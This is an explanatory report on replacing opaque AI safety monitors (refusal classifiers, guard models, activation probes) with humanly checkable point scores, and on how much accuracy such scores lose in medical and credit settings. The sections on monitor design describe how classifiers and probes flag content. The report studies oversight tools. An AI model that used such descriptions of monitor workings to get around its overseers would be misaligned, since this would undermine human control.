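# Humanly checkable scoring rules for AI safety monitors: what they cost in accuracy

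## What is a humanly checkable scoring rule?

A humanly checkable scoring rule is a short list of conditions, each worth a fixed number of points, that a person can work through by hand to reach the same verdict as the computer. Doctors use such rules to estimate a patient's risk, and lenders use them to decide on loans. To decide which requests a model should refuse and which of its outputs someone should look at, most AI developers use classifiers whose workings nobody can follow by hand. Replacing those classifiers with scoring rules would make the decisions easier to inspect but would probably make some of them worse. The loss in accuracy depends on exactly what a person is supposed to be able to check.

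### Safety monitors

A safety monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags or blocks what looks harmful. A monitor that decides whether a request gets an answer is called a refusal classifier. Anthropic runs refusal classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. By default, a blocked request usually goes to a less capable model.

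Such classifiers block some harmless queries and miss some harmful ones, and developers choose which error they prefer. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, knowing that many harmless questions would go to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut those diversions by about 85% in the company's testing.

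One of the three common kinds of safety monitor is the guard model, a language model trained for monitoring. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes its one job as reading a piece of content and deciding whether it is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. A guard model can screen the user's request, the main model's response, or both. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used guard model, has 8,030,261,248 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025).

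A prompted language model does the same job without special training. The developer writes a detection prompt, appends the message to it, and reads the verdict from the model's reply. Using a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of every interaction, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

An activation probe is much cheaper. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers, which the model has to produce anyway. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

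score = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The system squashes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and flags the message if the result exceeds a threshold. Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a prompted language model takes the uncertain ones. The cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while calling on it less than 10% of the time.

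A linear probe is too large to check easily by hand, though its arithmetic is much like a point score's, since it multiplies, adds up and compares the total with a threshold. With 4,096 activations per token, a 100-token message takes about 400,000 multiplications, and no single activation has a plain meaning. Other probes are even harder to check by hand. The one in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) passes 4,096 activations through six layers with 12.6 million parameters.

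### Sparse, simulatable, explained

These systems are neither sparse nor simulatable. A model is sparse if it uses only a few inputs, and simulatable if a person can work out its output from its inputs by hand in reasonable time. Lipton (2016) gave the standard account of simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: a person takes the input and the model's parameters and steps through every calculation. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human limits leave room for only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement. A model with eight billion parameters is too large to simulate by hand under any interpretation, but there is no agreed test for borderline cases. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured how often people picked a formula's correct output from several choices.

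Sparse models are not always simulatable. A neural network with only three inputs is sparse, but nobody can run it by hand. Lipton distinguished two senses of simulatability using decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with thousands of branches may need only ten questions to classify one case, so a person can retrace any single decision without understanding the whole tree. That is enough to handle a complaint but not to predict how the tree will classify future messages.

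A rule list for stroke risk meets both criteria. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces it as an example of a simulatable model. The list has seven if-then lines, which an algorithm derived from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The top line gives a one-year stroke risk of 58.9% for patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body. The paper calls simulatability a very strong constraint that usually works only when there are few inputs and the underlying relationship is simple.

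Many developers instead keep the opaque model and attach an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map over an image, a small model that imitates the big one, or a paragraph of reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this practice, mainly because such explanations can't be fully accurate. If an explanation matched the original model's calculation everywhere, it would be that model, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in the other 10% of cases, and its user generally can't tell which ones.

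A second model built to explain the first can reach all the same verdicts while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race correlates with age and criminal history, so race could matter in the approximation without being an input to COMPAS. Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. An explanation also adds a second model, so anyone looking for a fault has two models to debug.

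Rudin also argued that developers often lose no accuracy by using an interpretable model from the start. She made this claim chiefly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of prior arrests. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) still deny any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they grant that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy to some extent, especially in very small models, and that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data such as text. Because safety monitors start from raw text, her case against explanations applies to them more readily than her claim that interpretable models often lose no accuracy.

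Defenders of explanations mostly concede that explanations are approximate. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these don't reproduce the process behind the experts' judgements either. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to idealised scientific models, which people learn from even though they are strictly false. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested whether explanations help by randomly assigning factory workers and radiologists to see an AI's score either alone or with a heat map. The heat map raised performance by 7.7 percentage points among workers inspecting circuit boards and 4.7 points among radiologists looking for lung lesions.

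That is a benefit, but a different one from checkability. The workers could look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component was missing, but none of them could recompute the AI's score. Similarly, when a prompted language model adds a sentence of reasons to its verdict, the sentence may help a reviewer, but, as Lipton warned about generated explanations, it can be plausible without describing how the model reached its verdict.

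### A scorecard for scam messages

Suppose a messaging service flags likely scams with this card:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims official authority | +2 |
| Threatens a penalty | +2 |
| Asks for payment or personal details | +2 |
| Sets a deadline | +1 |
| **Flag the message at** | **5 or more** |

Rudin defines a scoring system as a sparse linear model with integer coefficients, and this rule is a very small example. Its points are invented, but in practice an algorithm would usually fit them to data. Rudin says people can handle seven items at once, plus or minus two, and this rule has four conditions. A person can also check every case, because four yes-or-no conditions allow only sixteen patterns. Five of those reach the threshold: the three two-point conditions together, with or without a deadline, and any two of them with a deadline.

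The first message reads, "This is the National Tax Office. You owe £480. Pay through the link below by 6 p.m. today or officers will come to arrest you." The message meets every condition, so it scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the service flags it.

A second message reads, "Hello from Millbrook Public Library. Your card expires on Friday. Reply with your date of birth to renew it, or you will lose your borrowing rights." It asks for personal details (+2) and sets a deadline (+1), which makes 3. People who add correctly can still disagree about the total, because they may differ on whether a public library is an official authority and whether losing borrowing rights is a penalty. Someone who answers no to both stops at 3 and lets the message through. One yes brings the score to 5 and flags the message, and two bring it to 7.

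### The sum, the judgements and the path

"Checkable" could mean three things for this card.

It could mean that anyone can check the final sum by adding the points for the four ticks and comparing the total with 5. This catches a programming error or an unannounced change to the threshold, but it doesn't help with the library.

"Humanly checkable" could mean that a person can check the judgement on each condition. The person reads the message, decides whether it threatens a penalty, and compares that answer with the system's tick. The conditions need a plain meaning for this to work, which is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. If the service kept the points but replaced the conditions with ones like "activation 2,107 exceeds 0.3", adding the points would be as easy as before, but nobody could tell whether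 a tick was right.

Or it could mean that a person can check the whole path from raw text to verdict, including the feature extractor, which turns raw text or activations into the scoring rule's inputs (here, the ticks). If a language model fills in the card, a reviewer can disagree with its tick for the library but can't retrace how the model produced it. If the service instead used word lists, so that "claims official authority" holds whenever the message contains one of twenty listed phrases, a clerk could reproduce every step. But the tax scam would lose its two points for authority if the sender wrote "T4x Office".

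| Design | Sum | Each judgement | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on word lists | yes | yes | yes |
| Points on plain conditions that a language model ticks | yes | yes | no |
| Points on a few unnamed activations | yes | no | no |
| Guard model, prompted language model or ordinary probe | no | no | no |

In one tempting design, a language model decides which plainly worded conditions on a scorecard are met. This design is the easiest to oversell, because the card looks like the whole decision even though a model with billions of parameters produces its inputs.

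A monitor can also have readable rules but no sum that a person can check. Anthropic wrote what it calls a constitution for its biology classifier, a set of rules separating allowed from blocked content, then built training data from it and retrained the classifier. Experts can read and criticise the rules, and Anthropic asked them to. But the trained classifier produces the verdict on each request, and nobody can recompute that verdict from the text of the rules.

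### Counting the errors

Comparing a checkable rule with an opaque one also takes some way of counting mistakes. Suppose the scam card meets 1,000 messages, 100 of them scams, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Some sources instead give specificity, the share of harmless cases let through, which is 95% here. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision depends on how common scams are. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that never flagged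 anything would get 90%.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.71. It is usually the main score reported for guard models. Artificial Analysis also reports it first, but lists recall and specificity separately because F1 does not show whether a monitor errs by missing harm or by blocking harmless content. An F1 score also depends on the test set as well as the monitor. The probe design in *Safety Beyond the Interface* scored 99.1% on one public dataset, WildJailbreak, and 82.7% on another, BeaverTails.

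Moving the service's threshold from 5 to 4 changes all of these figures but not the AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank cases. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two scams score 7 and 4 and two harmless messages score 5 and 0, the scam scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Easy cases can inflate the AUC. Rudin and colleagues describe a reported AUC in fertility medicine that looked high partly because the sample included many obvious cases.

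A score is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Rudin reproduces a five-item score for reoffending in which a total of 1 means a 50.0% risk of arrest within three years and a total of 4 means 95.3%. If that score is well calibrated, about half of the people with 1 point are arrested within three years. Halving every predicted probability would ruin the calibration but not change the AUC, which depends only on how the score ranks people.

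The accuracy cost of a checkable rule is how much worse it performs than an unconstrained model, one fitted for accuracy alone, on the same data and task. Its size depends on the performance measure. If an unconstrained model catches 90 of the 100 scams with the same 45 false alarms, the card's accuracy cost is ten points of recall, between five and six points of F1, or one point of plain accuracy.

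## How is a point score built, and where is accuracy lost?

To fit a scorecard, an algorithm needs past cases with known outcomes. It turns the raw variables into yes-or-no conditions, picks a few of them, gives each a whole number of points and estimates the probability that corresponds to each total. Each step can reduce accuracy, and does so far more when done carelessly. Comparing an opaque model with a crudely built scorecard therefore understates how accurate checkable rules can be.

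### From raw data to a card

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, fitted this card to records of biopsy patients. It predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Age 45 or over | +1 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

Age is a number, so the algorithm first has to replace it with conditions like "60 or over". It can make one condition for every value in the data and choose among them later. Liu and colleagues did this with 10,459 loan records and got 1,917 yes-or-no conditions. Points from conditions on the same variable can add up. On the card above, age adds nothing before 45, one point from 45 to 59 and four points from 60. For a patient who meets none of the other conditions, the corresponding risks are 27.8%, 34.6% and 57.9%.

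The risks come from a formula that squashes any total into the range from 0 to 1. For this card it is approximately

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − 3) / 3.14))

A total of 3 points means a 50% chance of cancer. Each further point multiplies the odds (the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer) by about 1.4. A doctor doesn't have to calculate this, because the card includes a table showing the risk for each total.

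### The problem an algorithm has to solve

Choosing the conditions and choosing the points are really one problem, since the best points for a condition depend on what else is on the card. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, wrote it down as a single optimisation and called their method RiskSLIM. It looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of conditions with non-zero points)

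Here n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is the total for case i (including a constant that every case receives), and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5.

The first term is the logistic loss, which is largest for confident mistakes. If the outcome happened and the card put its probability at 95%, the case adds about 0.05 to the sum. If the card put it at 5%, the case adds about 3. The second term adds a penalty, C₀, for every condition on the card, so a condition stays only if it lowers the loss by more than C₀. In practice, Ustun and Rudin often set C₀ close to zero and capped the number of conditions directly.

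SLIM, an earlier method from the same group, minimises the number of wrong verdicts instead. It gives a yes or no without probabilities, and its totals may rank cases poorly at thresholds other than the one it was built for. Ustun and Rudin recommend this approach when decisions always use one fixed threshold. Many refusal classifiers work this way, but an operator who expects to move the threshold would want RiskSLIM.

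The RiskSLIM problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly as the number of conditions grows. Without the whole-number rule and the limit on conditions, the loss is bowl-shaped, and an algorithm can follow the slope to the bottom. Whole-number cards are isolated points with no slope between them. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five conditions out of 57, and with ten possible non-zero values for each condition, that makes roughly 420 billion cards.

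RiskSLIM avoids checking every possible card. It splits the cards into regions and calculates a lower bound on the loss in each region, using a simple approximation that never exceeds the true loss. If the bound is worse than the loss of the best card found so far, it discards the region. When it stops, it reports how far its best card could still be from the optimum. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, with 20 minutes per dataset, RiskSLIM proved its five-condition cards optimal for mammograms and poisonous mushrooms, but a gap of 27.8% remained for spam email.

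That guarantee helps the developer measure how much accuracy the restrictions take away. If a card performs badly on its training data and the program has proved that no better card is possible under the restrictions, the restrictions are the cause. The developer can then relax one, perhaps by allowing a fifth condition, and see exactly how much accuracy improves.

### Rounding, with and without a multiplier

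Most scorecards in use came about more simply. Someone fitted an ordinary logistic regression, which produces fractional coefficients, and rounded them. Suppose the regression found four factors and a constant:

| | Fitted | Rounded | Multiplied by 10/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor A | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Factor B | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Factor C | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Factor D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | −1.2 | −1 | −4 |

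Plain rounding drops factors C and D, so the rounded card gives a case with both a risk of 27%, the same as a case with no factors, when it should be 35%. Rounding also exaggerates A and B, so a case with both gets 88% when it should get 71%.

Multiplying everything by 10/3 first makes every number whole, so rounding changes nothing. The case with A and B now has a total of 3, and dividing by 10/3 gives back the original 0.9 and its probability of 71%. Without that division, the cases would keep the same ranking, but the probabilities would be wrong because the formula would turn a total of 3 into 95%.

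FasterRisk, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, searches for a good multiplier. It first builds a regression one condition at a time. It keeps the ten best one-condition models, extends each with a second condition, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to the size limit. It then swaps single conditions in and out to collect alternatives whose loss is at most 30% higher. For each of these it tries 20 multipliers, usually from 1 to the value that brings the largest coefficient to 5. In the example, that largest multiplier is 5/1.5, or 10/3.

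Real coefficients rarely all become whole numbers at once, so some still have to be rounded. FasterRisk rounds them one by one, choosing up or down to limit the combined error, so the error from rounding one coefficient can offset the error from another. Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much this rounding can increase the loss. A coefficient with fractional part u contributes to the bound in proportion to u(1 − u), which is zero for a whole number and largest halfway between two whole numbers.

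The multiplier also allows finer distinctions. On a RiskSLIM card, every point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a five-point condition would multiply them by about 148. Few real factors are that strong, and RiskSLIM's mammogram card uses only the values −2, −1 and 1. FasterRisk can use the full range because it sets the value of a point separately. In Liu and colleagues' tests on nine datasets, it reached a lower loss than RiskSLIM at almost every card size and finished within five minutes. On the loan data, RiskSLIM took more than 15 minutes for any card with more than one condition. But FasterRisk can't prove that its card is the best possible, so a poor result could be due to either the restrictions or the search.

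### How much optimisation recovers

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with three common shortcuts, allowing at most five inputs on each card. Plain rounding works as described above. Rescaled rounding multiplies the coefficients so that the largest becomes 5, then rounds them, but doesn't divide the total by the same factor afterwards. Unit weighting gives every input +1 or −1, a practice that dates back to a 1928 parole study. The figures are AUCs on cases not used for fitting.

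| Task | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weights | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 0.620 | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.928 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.890 | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| Income over $50,000 | 0.787 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.854 |
| Response to a sales call | 0.574 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.760 |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.555 | 0.692 | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| Breast cancer | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.843 |

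The gain over the better shortcuts is about 0.02 to 0.05 on the first four tasks and almost zero on the last two. Plain rounding is a weak baseline. On the sales data, it rounded every coefficient to zero, so the card gave everyone the same score.

Optimisation made a larger difference to the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, which AUC doesn't measure. On the rearrest data, unit weights ranked people as well as RiskSLIM did, but their predicted risks differed from the observed rates by an average of 21.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM. On the spam data, the average difference was 29.5 points for rescaled rounding and 11.7 for RiskSLIM.

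Ustun and Rudin admit that their shortcuts leave out the judgement that experts add when they build a card by hand. They also raised the AUC on spam to 0.913 with a better shortcut. They fitted 1,100 regressions, rounded all of them, adjusted the points to reduce the loss and kept the best card. So a more careful procedure of any kind recovers most of the accuracy that plain rounding loses.

The spam card is a small text classifier. It adds points for the frequency of dollar signs and of the words "remove" and "free", and subtracts points for "HP" and "George", presumably because of whose mail the researchers had. A person could in principle check every step from text to verdict, but they would have to count words and work with decimals because the card multiplies its points by frequencies.

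### Four ways to lose accuracy

Even the best possible card gives something up, in up to four ways.

A point score loses accuracy by discarding inputs. Ustun and Rudin measured this with Massachusetts General Hospital on a scorecard that predicts seizures from recordings of brain activity. A logistic regression that used 29 of the 87 available inputs reached an AUC of 0.844. The best scorecard with four inputs reached 0.801, and a fifth input raised that to 0.816. These figures are rough, since the four-input scorecard's AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 depending on which fifth of the data they held back. A regression limited to four inputs, but allowed fractional coefficients, reached only 0.742 because its method of selecting inputs was worse.

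Thresholds also lose information. The mammogram card scores a 61-year-old woman the same as a 90-year-old, but quite differently from a 59-year-old. Extra thresholds reduce the loss, but each takes a line on the card that could have gone to another input. With no limit on lines, this loss almost disappears, because a score with enough steps per variable can follow nearly any curve. Liu and colleagues note that such models can be as accurate as the best machine learning models.

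The third loss comes from adding. A condition on a point score is worth the same number of points whatever else is true, but in some patterns its effect should depend on the other conditions. Suppose a bank wants to flag messages written in a language the customer doesn't normally use, and its card has the conditions "the message is in Spanish" and "the customer normally writes in Spanish". The card should flag a message when exactly one condition holds. If the conditions are worth a and b points and the threshold is t, then a and b must each be at least t. A message that meets neither condition scores 0 and must pass, so t is above 0. A message that meets both therefore scores at least 2t, and the card wrongly flags a customer who normally writes in Spanish for writing in Spanish, whatever points the bank chooses. The bank could add a third condition, "the language differs from the customer's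 usual one", but only if somebody has noticed the pattern. The seizure comparison can't show this kind of loss, because the 29-input regression also adds up its inputs.

Restricting points to whole numbers is the last source of lost accuracy, and probably the smallest if the points come from a good search. It also leaves the operator few thresholds to choose from. The scam card has only eight possible totals, from 0 to 7. If flagging at 5 produces a false positive rate of 5% and flagging at 6 produces 1%, no threshold gives 2%. Ustun and Rudin consider the short list of totals an advantage, because a person can explain each threshold in a plain sentence. On their four-input seizure card, a recording scores 2 or more exactly when it contains at least one of three named patterns.

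A developer can measure these losses by starting from an unconstrained model and adding the restrictions one at a time. The first restriction makes the model additive but keeps all the inputs and allows any number of thresholds. The next ones limit the model to few thresholds, then few inputs, then whole-number points. The restrictions interact, so the loss attributed to each depends somewhat on the order.

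### Why a good simple score may exist

None of this shows how large the total loss has to be. The argument that it is often small starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that most datasets allow many different models that predict about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. If there are very many good models, one of them may well be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is within a small margin of the best one's, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that kind that belong to the set. Take a large class of complex models that contains a smaller class of simple ones, as the class of all linear models contains the scorecards. Suppose at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's. Then,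 with probability at least 1 − ε, the best simple model's error on the training data is at most

L* + γ + b√(log(1/ε) / 2n)

where L* is the true error of the best complex model, b is the largest possible loss on one case and n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. A developer who searches only the simple class then gives up little more than γ.

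To estimate the chance that the Rashomon set includes a simple model, Semenova, Rudin and Parr treated the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are in the set, a sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are in the set, the sample has to contain 5,156 models for the same chance.

They concede that the sampling is artificial, since nobody chooses scorecards at random, but defend it as a rough picture of cases where the simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones, so that every complex model has a simple one nearby. Where that isn't true, the argument fails. In the bank example, a million complex models might all detect the mismatched language, and no card with the two original conditions would be among them. The argument also gives no guarantee when the Rashomon ratio is small.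 Nobody can compute the version of the set that the theorem needs, because it depends on errors on cases that haven't happened yet.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues recommend an indirect test, which is to run several unrelated algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. The test is easy to run, but it relies on a correlation that Semenova, Rudin and Parr observed on public datasets of mostly modest size.

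Noise may explain why simple models do so well in some fields. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios under the usual ways of training models. Criminal justice, healthcare and lending all involve noisy outcomes. For example, whether someone commits another crime depends on many things that no file records, so a complex model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one that uses the obvious facts.

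This makes the argument weaker for safety monitors. Whether a message asks for help with a weapon depends mostly on what the message says, even if reviewers disagree about borderline cases, so a more complex model can keep improving by reading the message better. The argument also requires simple models to lie close to complex ones, which is doubtful for raw text because someone has to invent the yes-or-no conditions before fitting starts.

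### A proof that simplifying costs something

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simple rules always give something up, in fairness as well as accuracy. In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits the top share. An applicant's true quality depends only on their features, not on which of two groups they belong to, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high quality. A simple score lumps together applicants with different features and gives them all their average quality.

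This example, adapted from the paper with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. There are 1,000 applicants, split evenly between an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, and an applicant is qualified only if they have both a good test result and a good essay. In the advantaged group, 450 applicants have a good test result, and 360 of those also have a good essay. In the disadvantaged group, 50 have a good test result, and 10 of those also have a good essay.

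For simplicity, the institution ignores essays, which leaves 500 applicants tied at the top. If it draws 100 of them at random, it admits on average 74 qualified people and 10 from the disadvantaged group. If it instead admits the 10 disadvantaged applicants who have both, then draws the other 90 at random from the rest of the tie, both averages rise, to about 76 qualified people and about 17 from the disadvantaged group.

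Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every simple score, as they define it, some more complex rule does at least as well on both measures no matter how many applicants the institution admits, and strictly better on both for at least one number of admissions. The general version of their result covers any score that ignores group membership and lumps together applicants of different quality, as most point scores do.

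A second result is that simplifying a rule can create an incentive to use group membership. An institution that cares only about quality gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group if it considers both test results and essays. Once it ignores essays, group membership becomes informative, because among applicants with a good test result, 80% of the advantaged group are qualified, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. Admitting only advantaged applicants now yields 80 qualified people out of 100 instead of 74, and excludes the other group entirely. Similarly, if a monitor's card drops the details that distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one, its operator has a reason to score the user's country instead.

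The theorem doesn't guarantee that a complex model will be fair. If the institution used both features and ignored group membership, all 100 people it admitted would be qualified, but on average fewer than three would come from the disadvantaged group, compared with ten under the simple score. The rule that improved both figures had to use group membership, which the law may forbid.

The two bodies of theory are compatible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that no two combinations of features have the same true quality, so grouping any of them together must cause some loss, though it can be arbitrarily small. They also compare simple scores with rules that use every applicant's true quality, which a model fitted to limited data has to estimate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr allow a loss of γ and ask when a simple model stays within it. The size of γ has to be measured for each task.

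## How much accuracy do medical and credit scores give up?

Hospitals and lenders have used point scores for decades, and researchers have often compared them with more complex models. When both use the same inputs, a well-built point score usually loses about 0.02 of AUC or less. The loss can be several times larger when the complex model has more inputs, as in the main studies of hospital early-warning scores. In nearly all of this research, people had put the data about patients or borrowers into a table with meaningful columns before anyone fitted a model.

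### Deaths in intensive care

Intensive-care units use point scores to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. OASIS uses 10 variables, SAPS II uses 17 and APACHE IV uses 142. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended FasterRisk to look for better scorecards. Their version can limit the number of variables as well as the number of conditions, so age can have several thresholds and still count as one variable.

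They fitted the cards to 30,238 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and let the algorithm choose from 49 variables available on the first day. They then tested the cards on roughly 100,000 patients treated at other US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

| Score | Variables | AUC in Boston | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| New card | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
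| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| New card | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| New card | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 |

The new 10-variable card beat OASIS by about 0.04 in both places, while the 15-variable card trailed the better version of APACHE by a smaller margin, 0.014. If a study compared only OASIS with a modern algorithm, it would therefore find a sizeable gap, but much of that gap would come from how OASIS's designers chose its variables and points, not from its small size.

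Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, had the highest AUC on the Boston data. They had about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for the cards. Zhu and colleagues plot the difference and call the performance comparable.

Going from 15 variables to 40 raised the AUC by 0.022 for the Boston patients but by only 0.005 for patients at the other hospitals. Some of the patterns the larger card used were probably specific to Boston. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Boston patients had all spent at least a day in intensive care, while the others had spent as little as four hours there.

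A person can still add up the 15-variable card, though it takes some patience. A 76-year-old gets 11 points for age, 12 for not being admitted for planned surgery and 9 for being on a ventilator. If the other 12 variables add nothing, the total is 32 and the risk of death is 2.1%. A blood urea nitrogen reading above 64 would add 7 points and raise the risk to 4.7%.

Being able to read the card also helped the researchers make it slightly more accurate. Their algorithm at first gave patients with the lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which means deep coma, a lower risk than slightly more responsive patients, because the training data contained few patients in the deepest coma. Zhu and colleagues noticed the mistake on the card and added a rule that risk must never fall as the coma deepens, along with similar rules for a few other variables. The 10-variable card's AUC at the other hospitals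 then rose from 0.840 to 0.844.

The new cards needed a lot of data to perform well. When Zhu and colleagues fitted a 10-variable card to only the 3,505 Boston patients with sepsis, it reached an AUC of 0.684 on sepsis patients elsewhere, while OASIS, an older score, reached 0.734. A card fitted to all the Boston patients reached 0.776 on the same test patients. When only a few thousand cases are available, an old score may still be the better choice.

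The old scores also looked badly calibrated, partly because the comparison favored the new cards. SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths in Boston as occurred. At the other hospitals, Zhu and colleagues first used 2,000 local patients to adjust the probabilities of their own cards only. Once they adjusted every score the same way, SAPS II's predicted deaths came close to the actual number, and OASIS was better calibrated than the new 10-variable card in seven of the eight ethnic and gender groups they examined.

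### Early warnings on the ward

Hospital wards use early-warning scores to spot patients who are about to get much worse. A nurse can work out the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, by adding points for bedside measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with two similar point scores and three proprietary AI systems on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The task was to predict whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

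The last two columns below show how many stays triggered an alert at each score's moderate-risk threshold, and how many of the 16,693 stays with a deterioration did so. Edelson and colleagues set the thresholds to match each score's recall to that of NEWS as closely as possible.

| Score | Type | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
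| NEWS2 | points | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | points | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | points | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

NEWS ranked patients as well as the Rothman Index and better than the Epic Deterioration Index, so a hospital can buy an AI system that is less accurate than a score added up on paper. But NEWS was clearly less accurate than eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones). eCART would have triggered alerts in 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS, a 36% reduction, and missed only 66 more deteriorations. At the high-risk threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while raising alerts in fewer stays.

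This gap of 0.066 isn't due only to the simple formulas, because eCART also has dozens more inputs. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores uses either. Both are plain numbers that a designer could put on a card, so a better point score might recover some of the missing accuracy, but nobody in the study built one.

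*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the causes. It compares the current eCART, which uses decision trees and 97 inputs, with an older version that uses logistic regression. Across 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals not used to develop the current version, that version had an AUC of 0.834, the regression 0.775 and NEWS 0.766. The regression was barely better than NEWS, which is summed by hand. But Churpek and colleagues didn't refit the regression with the 97 inputs, so the current version's advantage could come from the trees, the inputs or both.

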